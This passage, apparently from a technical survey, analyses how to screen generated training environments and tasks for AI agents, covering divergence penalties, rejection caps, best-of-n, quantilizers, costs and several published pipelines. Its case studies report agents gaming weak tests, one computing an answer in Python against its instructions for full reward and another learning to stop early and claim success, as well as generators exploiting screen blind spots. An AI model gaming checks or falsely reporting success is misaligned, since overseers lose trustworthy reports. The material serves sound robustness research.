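Both penalties prevented the collapse, and chi-squared scored higher in every row. The margin was small except in the grid, and for the language model it was smaller than the spread between the KL runs. Chi-squared also worked over a wider range of weights, which may matter more, because a developer without a gold score can't search for the best weight.

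In the four control environments, the penalties in the table apply to the situations the policy reached and the actions it took. For insulin dosing, penalising only the change in the policy's choice of action at each step worked much worse, and neither divergence improved on the original policy. Small changes in dose added up to very different glucose levels. An interactive world model could drift in the same way, with each frame close to what the original model would have produced but the whole rollout very different. A developer should therefore measure divergence over whole rollouts, including the agent's actions.

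Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, reach a similar conclusion from the theory of learning from fixed data. They argue that KL penalties are too weak to stop a model from exploiting regions with few labelled examples. With a chi-squared penalty, the amount of data needed to perform nearly as well as a given target model depends on how well the data covers that model's outputs. Less cautious methods may need data that covers the outputs of every model they could produce. The guarantee assumes that the labelled examples came from the reference model, so it would not apply to a screen trained on other worlds.

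Zhang and colleagues respond to Kwa and colleagues by using the Rényi divergences, a wider family that includes KL as a limiting case and ln(1 + χ²), a function of chi-squared. They prove that limiting any Rényi divergence of order above 1 keeps the expected reward finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. They also ran experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, making the rewards heavy-tailed by raising them to powers of up to 10, which preserved their ranking. Under a KL penalty, the gold score rose and then collapsed, while higher-order penalties kept the proxy and gold scores more closely aligned. Because the heavy tails were artificial, the experiments show what would help if such rewards arose but don't show that they are common.

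The chi-squared divergence is hard to use for long worlds. ln(1 + χ²) is at least as large as the KL divergence, so a generator with a KL divergence of 10 nats from the original has a chi-squared divergence of at least 22,000. A few worlds with very large probability ratios can dominate the average used to estimate chi-squared, and a sample of ordinary size may contain none of them.

### Useful changes the limit prevents

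The penalty limits improvements as well as exploitation. In the running example, a weight of 1 keeps the blind spot at 2.4% of generated worlds but leaves nearly half of the obvious faults in place. The yield is 0.80, compared with 0.86 at a weight of 0.2. The screen still catches most of these faults, so the main drawback is the compute used to generate worlds that it discards.

With Wolf and colleagues' task generator for code puzzles and the smaller solver, the share of useful tasks rose from 10.1% to 20.0%, and the share of the most common topic grew from 32% to 74%. The two-outcome formula gives a KL divergence of at least 0.04 nats for the first change and at least 0.37 nats for the second. In principle, a limit between these values would have allowed the improvement and prevented that much narrowing. The real divergences were probably larger, since both figures are minimums and the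 generator may have needed other changes to make more useful tasks.

Harmless changes also count against the limit. Gao and colleagues note that a model can move far in KL divergence without affecting the proxy or gold score, and that a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour substantially. A video generator could use up much of its allowance by changing the lighting in its worlds, without making any of them better or worse.

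Tight limits may even favour crude exploits. Rafailov and colleagues found that in models with tighter KL limits, an answer's length alone was a better predictor of whether training had made that answer more likely. They suggest that models with little room to change rely more on simple features. For a video generator, such a feature might be a lack of motion.

As an agent improves, it will eventually need worlds that the original generator rarely makes. The developer can then make the current generator the new reference, ideally after people have inspected its output, but this lets the generator diverge by the full KL limit again. Gao and colleagues assume that the square root of KL divergence adds up over successive stages of training. If so, two stages of 1 nat each can move the generator 4 nats from the original, which is enough for its output to consist entirely of worlds from a blind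 spot that made up 2% of the original's output.

Even a perfectly enforced limit does not remove faults the generator had before tuning. In the running example, 3.8% of accepted worlds are faulty with no tuning. The false clean lift in *MiraBench* also arose without pressure from a screen, and a penalty that keeps a generator close to its original behaviour makes such an error harder to remove by training.

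## Caps on rejection rates and on the number of candidates

A developer can cap the share of worlds that the screen may discard, or the number of candidates drawn for each world kept. Either cap is simpler to enforce than a KL limit, which requires estimating the divergence. The guarantees for such caps are mathematical and apply to any generator, but the related experiments come from programming tasks, simulated control and image generation. No published experiment seems to have tested a rejection cap on generated worlds, or on any generator tuned to pass its screen.

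### What one round of filtering can do

With π(x), a(x) and *A* again for a world's probability, its acceptance rate and the overall acceptance rate, the probability of world *x* among accepted worlds is

π_acc(x) = π(x) · a(x) / A

The acceptance probability a(x) cannot exceed 1, and if the screen rejects at most a share *r* of all worlds, *A* is at least 1 − r. Therefore

π_acc(x) / π(x) ≤ 1 / (1 − r)

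If the classifier rejects a fraction r of the generated worlds, the ratio of a world's probability among accepted worlds to its probability among generated ones is at most 1/(1 − r). The same limit applies to any kind of world, including one in the classifier's blind spot, because the probability of a kind is the sum of the probabilities of its worlds. The KL divergence of the accepted worlds from the generated ones is the average logarithm of this ratio over the accepted worlds, so it is at most −ln(1 − r).

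| Rejection cap | Largest growth of any kind | Largest KL (nats) | Highest share of a 2% blind spot | Highest share under a KL limit of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.33 times | 0.29 | 2.7% | 20% |
| 50% | 2 times | 0.69 | 4% | 34% |
| 90% | 10 times | 2.3 | 20% | 74% |

The last two columns differ so much because KL divergence is an average. A rare kind can grow tenfold and barely affect the average if everything else stays nearly the same, whereas the cap limits each kind separately. The cap also rules out the problem with heavy-tailed scores that Kwa and colleagues found, because the average of any non-negative score can rise by at most the factor the cap allows for each kind.

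Verine, Pydi and colleagues (2023) prove the converse in *Optimal Budgeted Rejection Sampling for Generative Models*. If a distribution makes no outcome more than *K* times as common as it was before filtering, some filter that accepts at least one candidate in *K* produces exactly that distribution. Tightening the bound therefore requires knowing something about the screen. In the running example, the screen rejects 25.1% of worlds and raises the blind spot's share from 2% to 2.64%, almost the maximum of 2.67% that the bound allows.

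### Repeated rounds multiply the bound

The guarantee compares accepted worlds with the generator's current output. If the developer retrains the generator on the accepted worlds, the next round starts from the shifted mixture. With acceptance rates A₁, A₂, …, A_k, and retraining that reproduces each accepted mixture exactly, no kind can grow by more than

1 / (A₁ · A₂ · … · A_k)

At a rejection rate of 25%, a blind spot's share of the generator's output can grow by a factor of up to (1/0.75)^10, or about 17.8, in ten rounds. A blind spot that began at 2% of the output could reach 36% in that time, and could make up all of it after 14 rounds.

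A per-round cap alone can also fail without ever being reached. In the running example, the rejection rate only falls, from 25.1% in the first round to 3.3% after fifty retrainings. A 30% cap would therefore never take effect, even though three in four accepted worlds are faulty by the end.

The developer therefore also needs a limit on the whole run, based on the product of the acceptance rates from the first round on. Suppose the limit lets any kind of world triple its share of the output, so the product must not fall below one third. In the running example, the product is 0.363 after eight retrainings and would fall to 0.328 after a ninth. The developer stops at eight, when blind-spot worlds make up 5.1% of the generator's output. Further retraining would bring little benefit, since the first round already removed nearly all the obvious faults.

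This bookkeeping doesn't work for a generator trained by reinforcement learning, because its output can change a lot between two measurements of the rejection rate, and the rate falls as the generator learns to pass the classifier. Even a generator retrained on accepted worlds can violate the bound if it generalises from them and produces some kinds of world more often than they appeared in its training set.

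### Best-of-*n*

Best-of-*n* selection discards all but one of *n* candidates, so no kind of world can become more than *n* times as common. To find its KL divergence, replace each candidate's score with its rank *v*, the share of the generator's worlds that score lower. If ties are negligible, ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The highest of *n* ranks has density n·v^(n−1), so the divergence is

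∫ n·v^(n−1) · ln[ n·v^(n−1) ] dv = ln n − (n − 1)/n

with the integral running from 0 to 1. Ties can only lower it, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) treats the formula as an upper bound for this reason. At *n* = 16, it gives 1.84 nats.

A blind spot does the most damage if its worlds outscore all others. One of them is then selected whenever the batch contains any. For a blind spot with share *q* and a batch of *n* candidates, the probability of this is 1 − (1 − q)^n. With a 2% share and 16 candidates, it is 1 − 0.98^16, or 27.6%. A KL limit of 1.84 nats would allow a probability of about 63%, so the number of candidates is again the tighter limit.

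To keep the same blind spot below 10% of the winners, the developer could draw at most five candidates. The developer can draw more when the blind spot is rarer. One that makes up 0.01% of the original output supplies at most 0.16% of the winners with *n* = 16 candidates, though it could supply 71% with the 12,500 candidates per prompt that Coste and colleagues drew. The winner's score becomes misleading more slowly as *n* increases, since Afrin and Shihab's bound on how much the score is overstated grows only with the square root of ln *n*.

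### Regenerating until a world passes

With a pass/fail screen, a developer may simply regenerate a world for the same prompt until one passes. Limiting the number of attempts then works differently from limiting *n*. Suppose a prompt's worlds pass with probability *A* and the developer stops after *m* attempts. World *x* is the first to pass on attempt *j* with probability (1 − A)^(j−1) · π(x) · a(x). Adding up the attempts from 1 to *m*, and dividing by the probability that any of them succeeds, gives

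π(x) · a(x) / A

The limit *m* cancels out because a world accepted on the fortieth attempt is as likely to be faulty as one accepted on the first, as long as the attempts are independent and use the same prompt.

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) derives the same law for language-model agents that retry a step until a verifier accepts it. If each attempt has probability *a* of being correct and accepted, and probability *b* of being wrong and accepted, then an accepted answer is wrong with probability b/(a + b), and getting one takes 1/(a + b) attempts on average. For the running example's screen, these formulas give an error rate of 3.8% and an average of 1.34 attempts.

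Prompts differ in difficulty, however, and the limit determines which ones end up in the training set. Suppose a developer has 900 easy prompts and 100 hard ones. For the easy prompts, 80% of worlds pass, and 2% of those that pass are faulty. For the hard prompts, 5% of worlds pass, and 60% of those are faulty.

| Attempts allowed | Hard prompts with an accepted world | Faulty share of accepted worlds | Worlds generated | Yield |
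|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.4% | 1,000 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 23 | 3.4% | 1,577 | 0.56 |
| 50 | 92 | 7.4% | 2,971 | 0.31 |
| No limit | 100 | 7.8% | 3,125 | 0.30 |

A low limit on attempts reduces the share of faulty worlds and raises the yield, but it loses most of the hard prompts, which may include the situations the agent most needs to practise. The developer could list the prompts that ran out of attempts and have people write or repair worlds for some of them.

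Regeneration also weakens the guarantee from an overall rejection rate. On the first attempt, 27.5% of these worlds fail. If they were discarded and not regenerated, no kind of world could become more than 1.38 times as common. With unlimited attempts, the faulty worlds that can pass grow 4.5 times as common, from 1.7% of the generator's first attempts to 7.8% of the training set. Hard prompts have a 5% acceptance rate, so a kind of world can become up to 20 times as common within those prompts, which the overall rate doesn't show. A developer who regenerates worlds therefore has to apply the cap to each prompt.

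*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this effect on code. Language models wrote solutions to programming tasks from the HumanEval benchmark until one passed the benchmark's unit tests. A much more thorough set of tests then showed which of the accepted programs were correct. The share of wrong programs among the accepted ones rose with the number of attempts, because the models solved easy tasks within a few tries and mostly hard ones remained. The increase was steep for Llama-3.1-70B and much more gradual for the Code Llama and Command models, a difference Stroebl and colleagues could not explain.

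They also worked out the best limit on attempts when a correct program earns one point and a wrong one loses several. With a four-point penalty, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared, even though they treated computation as free. With a high enough penalty, it was best not to attempt the tasks at all. For worlds, the equivalent penalty is the harm that a faulty world does to the agent, which a developer would have to estimate.

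### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more general version of the cap in a 2016 workshop paper. A *quantilizer* ranks the actions in a trusted base distribution by a proxy score and picks at random from the top share *q*. With *q* = 10%, it never makes an action more than ten times as likely as the base distribution does. Let c(x) be any non-negative cost that the proxy omits, and γ the base distribution. Then

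E_quantilizer[ c(x) ] ≤ (1/q) · E_γ[ c(x) ]

According to MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer's expected cost is at most 10 times the base distribution's at *q* = 10% and at most 100 times at *q* = 1%. No other strategy with the same kind of guarantee achieves a better proxy score. As a screen, a quantilizer has a rejection rate of exactly 1 − *q*.

To choose each world, the developer could draw 16 candidates from a frozen copy of the original generator and pick one of the top four at random. If the classifier's blind spot covers 2% of the generator's output, worlds from it could then make up at most 8% of those chosen, compared with 27.6% under best-of-16. But the developer would often pass over the highest-scoring candidate. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, but a frozen generator at least provides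 a base distribution that is easy to sample.

The guarantee depends on the quality of that distribution. In the running example, 20% of the original generator's output is faulty, so a limit of ten times the original fault rate permits every chosen world to be faulty. A very small *q* is also dangerous if worlds in the classifier's blind spot get the highest scores. If those worlds fill the top 2% of the ranking and *q* = 2%, the quantilizer would choose only from them.

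Taylor also showed that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. If each of ten choices can become ten times as likely, a particular sequence of ten can become ten billion times as likely. Repeated retraining compounds in the same way.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, found that a quantilizer's guarantee holds only if there is a limit on how far the proxy can underrate an action, though it may overrate one by any amount. Without that limit, imitating the base distribution still guarantees some level of performance, but a quantilizer does not. When only the overrating has a limit, either imitation or full optimisation offers a better guarantee than a quantilizer.

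Carey then tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using recordings of people as the base distribution. In one, the true goal was to make a one-legged robot travel without falling, and the misleading proxy was how far it leaned forward. Agents trained by reinforcement learning on the proxies scored well on the proxies but badly on the true goals. The quantilizers beat these agents on all three tasks.

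With *q* = 1%, the robot's quantilizer did substantially better than plain imitation of all the recordings, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, driving a car up a hill and playing video pinball. Pinball was the only task where the guarantee applied. Carey points out that the quantilizers had limited recordings and only approximated the ideal strategy. The pinball set had 380 recordings, so the top 1% contained about four.

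### Stricter screens use up the cap faster

Reducing false acceptances usually means rejecting more sound worlds. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of verifiers for reinforcement learning, reports an extreme case in mathematics. The reward model AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers made by corrupting correct ones, but rejected 39.2% of correct answers.

If a screen had these rates and 80% of generated worlds were sound, it would reject 51% of all worlds. Only 0.8% of the accepted worlds would be faulty, compared with 3.8% in the running example. But if those faulty worlds were all of one kind that always passes, each round of retraining would multiply their ratio to sound worlds by 1/0.608, or 1.64, instead of 1.10. After ten rounds, 42% of the generator's output would be faulty, compared with 6% under the running example's more lenient screen.

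A limit on the whole run resolves part of this conflict. If it allows any kind of world to triple, the strict screen uses up most of the allowance in the first round and would exceed it in the second. The developer therefore stops after one retraining, when 0.8% of generated worlds are faulty. The lenient screen doesn't reach a rate that low after any number of rounds.

A cap per round is a cruder tool because it limits useful and harmful strictness alike. A 25% cap would rule out the ensemble of five classifiers with the same blind spot, which speeds up the drift. It would also rule out the pair in which the second classifier catches most of what the first one misses, which reverses the drift.

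### When the screen wants to reject more than the cap allows

Suppose a change of prompts leaves the running example's generator producing 60% sound worlds, 38% obviously faulty worlds and 2% blind-spot worlds. The screen now rejects 42% of all the worlds, which exceeds the 25% cap. The developer can admit some of the rejected worlds to stay within the cap, or stop and investigate.

If the developer admitted rejected worlds at random until 75 of every 100 had passed, the faulty share of accepted worlds would rise from 6.7% to 25%. Even with a perfect ranking of the rejected worlds, the share would be 20%, because only 60 worlds in every 100 are sound and the cap requires accepting 75. In return for training the agent on many known faults, the developer would reduce the growth of the small blind spot relative to sound worlds in that round from 10% to about 6%.

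If the developer does admit them, the choice of which to admit matters. Verine and colleagues derive the best rule for the case where the goal is to match a set of real examples. A classifier estimates the ratio w(x) between how common an example is in the real data and in the generator's output, and the filter accepts it with probability

min[ c · w(x), 1 ]

The constant *c* is set so that the overall acceptance rate just meets the budget. The filter therefore keeps everything above a certain ratio and thins out the rest in proportion to how overproduced it is.

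Verine and colleagues tested the rule on a diffusion model for small images. They measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares generated and real images statistically. A lower FID means a closer match.

| Share of images accepted | FID |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.97 |
| 75% | 1.77 |
| 50% | 1.58 |
| 25% | 1.57 |

Rejecting half the images achieved almost all of the improvement, so a 50% cap on rejections would have sacrificed almost none of it. But nobody had tuned this generator to pass the classifier, and FID might not detect a rare fault that the classifier missed.

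In another experiment, they fine-tuned a generator of faces to work with a filter that accepted half its output. After filtering, the images covered more of the variety in the real data (65% instead of 58%), but a smaller share of them looked realistic (74% instead of 80%). A world generator trained this way might also become more varied and rely more on its screen to remove faulty worlds.

Halting for review takes time, but it can show what caused the alarm. The rejection rate would also have risen to about 41% if the generator had stayed the same and the screen had begun to reject 30% of sound worlds instead of 10%. Of 200 rejected worlds, about 28 would be sound if the generator had changed, and about 117 if the screen had. The developer should undo the change of prompts in the first case and retrain the screen in the second. Inspecting 200 worlds at five minutes each takes about 17 hours.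 The developer would also have to inspect accepted worlds, because the screen rejects few of the worlds that exploit its blind spots.

The agent can keep training during the review. The developer can continue to filter its worlds with the strict screen and suspend only the generator's retraining, so that the extra rejections affect only this batch. No kind of world can then be more than 1.73 times as common among the worlds that reach the agent as in the generator's output. Until the review is over, the yield falls from 0.72 to 0.54, and the generator has to produce a third more worlds to keep the agent supplied.

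## Combined defences, their yield and their cost

A developer will usually run several defences at once, and most of them discard some sound worlds. The defences can be compared by the cost of each accepted sound world. The measurements below come from pipelines that generate training environments, though none of their developers trained the generator to pass the checks.

### The cost formula

Let c_gen be the cost of generating one world, c_screen the average cost of screening it, and *Y* the yield. The cost per accepted sound world is

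C = (c_gen + c_screen) / Y

The developer pays for every world, including rejected ones, so a lower yield raises the cost of each world worth having. If generating a world costs 1 unit and screening it costs 0.05, the running example's yield of 0.72 gives a cost of 1.05 / 0.72 = 1.46 units for each world worth having.

An audit costs roughly the same amount, *F*, per batch, whatever its size. For a batch of *N* generated worlds, it adds *F* / (*N* · *Y*) to the cost of each sound world.

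Other losses are hard to put a price on. The yield does not reflect the unfamiliar worlds rejected for uncertainty. Audits also cause delay. At five minutes each, inspecting 500 worlds takes about 42 hours, while the agent either waits or trains on unchecked worlds. A classifier reserved for auditing also can't be used to filter worlds.

### One pipeline, step by step

The table below is illustrative, because all its rates and costs are invented. It follows a single batch of 100,000 worlds from the running example's original generator, under these assumptions:

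- Generating a world costs 1 unit and each classifier run costs 0.05. The second classifier runs only on worlds that the first accepted.
- The second classifier accepts 20% of blind-spot worlds. It has the same rates as the first on other worlds, and its errors are independent.
- The uncertainty rule rejects 15% of the remaining sound worlds, 40% of the obvious faults and 60% of the blind-spot worlds. It uses scores the classifiers have already produced, so it costs nothing to run.
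- The developer may reject at most 40% of all worlds. To stay within this cap, the developer readmits, at random, worlds that only the uncertainty rule rejected.
- For the audit, a hidden classifier checks 10,000 accepted worlds and people inspect 500. Each inspection costs 10 units, and the audit discards nothing.

The last column shows what happens if the second classifier shares the first's blind spot and the uncertainty rule rejects none of the worlds in that blind spot.

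| After this step | Share accepted | Faulty share of accepted | Yield | Cost per sound world | Faulty share if the blind spot is shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | 100% | 20% | 0.80 | 1.25 | 20% |
| First classifier | 74.9% | 3.8% | 0.72 | 1.46 | 3.8% |
| Second classifier | 65.2% | 0.7% | 0.65 | 1.68 | 3.0% |
| Uncertainty rule | 55.3% | 0.3% | 0.55 | 1.97 | 3.5% |
| Cap of 40% on rejection | 60.0% | 0.5% | 0.60 | 1.82 | 3.3% |
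| Hidden audit | 60.0% | 0.5% | 0.60 | 1.91 | 3.3% |

Each step takes more generation than the last to remove a faulty world. For every 1,000 sound worlds supplied, the first classifier removes 210 faulty ones and requires 208 extra units of generation, or about 1 unit each. The second removes 33 at 6.6 units each, and the uncertainty rule removes 3.4 at 86 units each. The uncertainty rule is therefore worth using only if one faulty world harms the agent more than 86 extra units of generation would help it.

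The cap reverses about half of the uncertainty rule's rejections, which lowers the cost but slightly raises the share of accepted worlds that are faulty. In return, no kind of world can be more than 1.67 times as common among accepted worlds as among generated ones.

If both classifiers share the blind spot, the developer pays about 29% more per sound world than with one classifier, before the cost of the audit, and the share of faulty worlds falls only from 3.8% to 3.3%. The acceptance rate is almost the same when the second classifier catches most of the faulty worlds that the first one misses.

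The hidden audit can distinguish the two cases. If the hidden classifier has the same rates as the second one and also errs independently, it rejects 10.4% of the accepted worlds in the good case and 12.3% in the bad one, a gap about six times the sampling error. But the developer has to know that the hidden classifier wrongly rejects 10% of sound worlds. If the true figure were 12%, the good case would look like the bad one, so people still have to inspect some worlds.

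Human audits take more work as the screening improves. To estimate the faulty share with a standard error of a quarter of its value, people have to find about 16 faulty worlds. At a faulty share of 3.8%, this takes about 400 inspections, or 33 hours. At 0.5%, it takes about 3,100 inspections, or nearly 260 hours, and adds 0.52 units to the cost of each sound world, about as much as the second classifier and the uncertainty rule combined.

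The drawback of holding the hidden classifier in reserve is greatest when the other two miss the same faults. Using it as a third filter would then cut the share of faulty worlds from 3.3% to about 0.75%, but would also reject a tenth of the sound ones.

### Imagined robot rollouts: 11% to 18% kept

Real filters can discard far more than the 40% allowed in the example. In *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy to pick up a container and empty it in the simulator RoboTwin. Part of the training data was rollouts from a video world model. They compared two such models, WorldSync and CtrlWorld, and generated 3,000 rollouts per round with each, over two rounds.

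The first filter was a learned reward model that scored a video's progress toward completing the task. The second was meant to catch false successes by comparing the rotation of the robot's arms in the video with the rotation that the commands should have produced. In one generated video the robot lifted and emptied a cup, but when Chen and colleagues replayed the same actions in the simulator, the cup stayed where it was.

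| World model and round | Passed progress filter | Passed both filters | Share kept | Policy success after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorldSync, first | 1,114 | 553 | 18.4% | 57% |
| WorldSync, second | 1,088 | 365 | 12.2% | 65% |
| CtrlWorld, first | 962 | 452 | 15.1% | 54% |
| CtrlWorld, second | 909 | 323 | 10.8% | 57% |

Both policies started at 52%. Each success rate comes from 100 test episodes and has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the final gap of 8 points is only suggestive. The policies also trained on expert demonstrations and on successful attempts in the simulator, and the comparison included no policy trained on unfiltered rollouts. Before Chen and colleagues revised the filtering, success in their reproduction of the underlying method fell from 59% to 46% and then 14%. But that was on a different task, so it does not show how much the new filters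 helped.

The developer had to generate between 5.4 and 9.3 rollouts for each one kept. The number generated per sound rollout is higher if some of the kept ones are faulty. With WorldSync, the same filters kept 22% more rollouts in the first round than with CtrlWorld, so improving the generator can reduce the number of rollouts needed without loosening the screen.

A tuned generator could exploit two features of the second filter. First, Chen and colleagues divide each rollout's rotation error by the median error among the rollouts that passed the first filter, so the second filter would keep just as many rollouts if all the errors doubled. Second, the formula lets a rollout make up for a poor rotation match if its gripper closes further from where an expert's gripper closed. These features may not matter much if nobody optimises against the filter.

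### Synthetic websites: repair instead of rejection

A developer can also repair faulty worlds. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, generated 500 websites with 6,842 tasks for training web agents. The raw sites averaged 12.4 defects each, such as broken links, placeholder text and prices that differed between pages. Missing controls or workflow steps were less common but the most likely to make a task impossible.

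Fixed rules checked the links, the database and the connections between them, while learned verifiers looked for defects in content and consistency. A repair program then corrected the defects in order of importance, and the checks ran again. The share of tasks that could be completed rose from 48.6% to 94.8%. Zhang and colleagues report that agents trained on the repaired sites learned better policies and transferred better to three existing web benchmarks.

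The cost formula shows when repairing impossible tasks is cheaper than discarding them. Suppose generating and checking a task costs *c*, and the checks identify the impossible tasks correctly. If those tasks are discarded, each usable task costs c / 0.486. If they are repaired instead, adding an average of *ρ* per generated task, each usable task costs (c + ρ) / 0.948. Repair is therefore cheaper whenever *ρ* is below 0.95*c*.

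Repair also preserves variety and uses little of a rejection cap. But the loop stops when the checks find no more critical defects, so it favours sites whose remaining defects those checks miss. Even when an agent can complete a task, the task's success test may also accept the wrong result.

### CUA-Gym's five conditions

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-GYM*, generated tasks for agents that operate desktop and web applications. One coding agent writes a script that sets up the starting state and another that produces the finished state. A second coding agent writes the reward program from the task description. It can inspect both states but not the scripts that produced them, because an agent that wrote both sides tended to check the construction steps instead of the task. A task passes only if it meets five conditions:

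1. The setup script runs without error.
2. The script for the finished state runs without error.
3. The reward program gives the finished state a score of 1.
4. It gives the starting state a score of 0.
5. It contains none of a list of forbidden shortcuts, such as awarding points because a file exists.

The agents get up to five rounds to meet these conditions, with feedback after each failure. Several language models then vote on the surviving tasks, and a strong agent attempts them. A vision-language model separately judges the agent's final screen, and if its verdict differs too much from the reward program's, the task goes back for revision.

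The vote removed about 3,100 tasks and the trial attempts removed another 1,278, leaving 32,112. Together, these two later stages kept about 88% of the tasks they received. The whole pipeline kept a smaller share, because these figures leave out tasks that never met the five conditions.

Wang and colleagues trained two models by reinforcement learning on 10,858 of the tasks. The success rate on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop tasks, rose from 54.5% to 62.1% for the smaller model and from 62.2% to 72.6% for the larger. They also improved by 3.7 and 2.0 points on a web benchmark whose sites were not in the training set. Each model was trained only once, and neither was compared with a model trained on unfiltered tasks, so the results show that the accepted tasks were useful but not how much the checks contributed.

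The third and fourth conditions test the reward program at only two states, and an agent can reach many others. Suppose the task is to sort a spreadsheet by date, and the reward program checks only that the earliest date is in the first row. It scores the starting state 0 and the finished state 1, but an agent could earn full reward by moving one row. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such loose checks may remain. They add that a reward based on the final state gives the same score to a clean edit and a destructive sequence that ends in the same state.

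The agents that write the tasks also learn about the checks from the feedback. When a reward program contains a forbidden shortcut, the agent learns which one before it tries again. Wang and colleagues also used rejections from the first generation pass to improve the written guidance that both agents receive. This probably raises the yield, but it makes the rejection rate a less independent measure of quality.

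### An audit of three pools of terminal tasks

In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) audited three collections of generated tasks for agents that work in a command-line terminal. GPT-5.4 read each task's instructions, environment files and tests, without running anything, and gave the task one of eight labels.

| Pool | Clean | Tests too weak |
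|---|---|---|
| TMax | 35.8% | 40.4% |
| TermiGen | 10.1% | 51.4% |
| TerminalTraj | 3.3% | 67.2% |

Tests are too weak if an agent can pass them without solving the task. In one TMax task, the agent had to repair a C++ program and use it to compute a route. The tests checked that an executable existed and that the answer file was correct, but never ran the program. The agent's C++ program kept timing out, so the agent computed the answer in Python, which the instructions forbade, and received full reward.

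Even the clean labels are doubtful. Claude Opus 4.8 judged 120 of the TMax tasks without seeing the first labels. It agreed with 94 of the 105 labels that marked a task as defective, but with only 6 of the 15 that marked one as clean. Fifteen is a small sample, but the result suggests that 35.8% is too high.

The audit covered the pools as released and did not test the checks their makers had applied, so its figures are fault rates in available training data, not the failure rate of a particular screen. The pools also had different purposes. *Tmax* (2026) describes a set built for reinforcement learning, with explicit control over difficulty and diversity, but neither control makes a test strict. *Large-Scale Terminal Agentic Trajectory Generation from Dockerized Environments* (2026) presents TerminalTraj as a way to produce demonstrations, and TermiGen's makers also used their tasks to collect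 them. Weak tests are a smaller problem for demonstrations than for reinforcement learning, where an agent can discover and repeat whatever passes.

Yao and colleagues then filtered TMax for their own training. They kept only tasks that were labelled clean and that GPT-5.4, working as an agent, solved in at least one of two attempts. This left about 3,500 of 14,399 tasks, or 24%. Models with 2 to 27 billion parameters gained more from reinforcement learning on these tasks than the TMax developers had reported for the full set. On average, the gains were 106% larger on one benchmark and 30% larger on another. The training set-ups were nearly the same, so this is the best evidence among these pipelines that stricter screening can be worth discarding three-quarters of the tasks.

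A comparison using training sets of equal size gave a smaller difference. An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 12.5 points on four benchmarks before training, 17.7 after training on 3,500 random TMax tasks, and 19.4 after training on the filtered ones. The run on filtered tasks also penalised repetitive commands, so filtering may account for only part of the 1.7-point difference.

Faulty tasks can also mislead an audit that uses tasks from the same pool. In an early experiment on unfiltered TermiGen tasks, Yao and colleagues gave partial credit for passing some of the tests. Reward and scores on similar tasks rose, while scores on the outside benchmarks fell. The agent had mainly learned to stop early and claim success. Training the model beforehand on more varied demonstrations prevented the decline, even with the same faulty tasks.

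### Checks that run the world

Some of these checks execute the world's code, while others rely on a learned model's judgment. *Endless Terminals* (2026) uses execution for every check. Tests confirm that each environment is set up correctly, further tests define the required end state, and a capable model has to solve the task at least once. One 7-billion-parameter model solved 10.7% of held-out tasks before training on the pipeline's tasks and 53.3% afterwards. The held-out tasks came from the same pipeline.

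A generator can't talk its way past an execution check, but each check covers only certain faults:

| Fault | Run the tests before any work | Run a reference solution | Run an attempted shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests pass with no work done | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Task is impossible | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Tests accept a shortcut | Missed | Missed | Caught for that shortcut only |
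| A readable file contains the answer | Missed | Missed | Caught if the attempt uses the file |
| Tests expect a wrong answer | Missed | Caught if the solution is independent | Missed |

A reference solution can miss errors in the tests if it isn't independent of the program that produced the expected answers. In one TMax task, the agent had to find the latest video frame before a given time. The program that supplied the expected answers ran a binary search on unsorted data, so the agent's correct program failed. Running that reference program against the tests would not have revealed the mistake, because the expected answers contained it too.

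Keeping only the tasks that a capable model can solve can even favour weak tests. Suppose the model passes the tests in 50% of its attempts on each sound task and 95% on each weakly tested one. With two attempts per task, it solves 75% of the sound tasks and 99.75% of the weakly tested ones. If the developer retrains the generator on the solved tasks, the ratio of weakly tested to sound tasks grows by a factor of 1.33 per round, faster than the 1.10 in the running example. With eight attempts the factor falls to 1.004, but the check takes up to four times as many runs.

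A learned classifier can detect an exposed answer or a missing test that no planned execution would reveal. However, its mistakes are harder to list in advance, and a generator can exploit them by changing how a world looks. The classifier and the solvability check therefore work well together.

For video world models, running an agent inside the world is a weak check, because the same model generates both the mistakes and their consequences. The developer has to replay the actions in a trusted simulator or on a real robot. Replaying every rollout would remove much of the reason for using a learned world, so replay is better suited to an audit sample.

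### Where the defences help or hinder each other

A second classifier that catches most of the first one's blind spot works well with retraining. In the running example, one round of retraining on worlds that both classifiers accept lowers the cost per sound world from 1.68 to 1.36 units and cuts the share of faulty worlds from 0.7% to about 0.15%. If the classifiers share the blind spot, the cost still falls, to 1.39, but the faulty share rises from 3.0% to 3.5%. A developer who tracked only cost would see almost the same improvement in both cases, so this combination needs an independent audit.

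Tight KL limits raise the cost of screening because the generator keeps producing obvious faults that the screen has to discard. With one classifier, the round of retraining that removes most of these faults cuts the cost from 1.46 to 1.21 units.

Unanimity and uncertainty rejection both use up the same rejection allowance. Under a limit that lets any kind of world become up to three times as common over the whole run, the first classifier alone allowed eight rounds of retraining, but the combined pipeline allows only two. This hardly matters if the classifiers don't share a blind spot, since one round brings the generator's share of faulty worlds down to 0.5%. If they do share one, stopping early also prevents further drift.

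Execution checks and repairs are best run before the learned classifiers, because they can remove impossible tasks and broken environments and so save classifier time. If the developer repairs those worlds instead of discarding them, more of the rejection allowance remains for faults that only a classifier can find.
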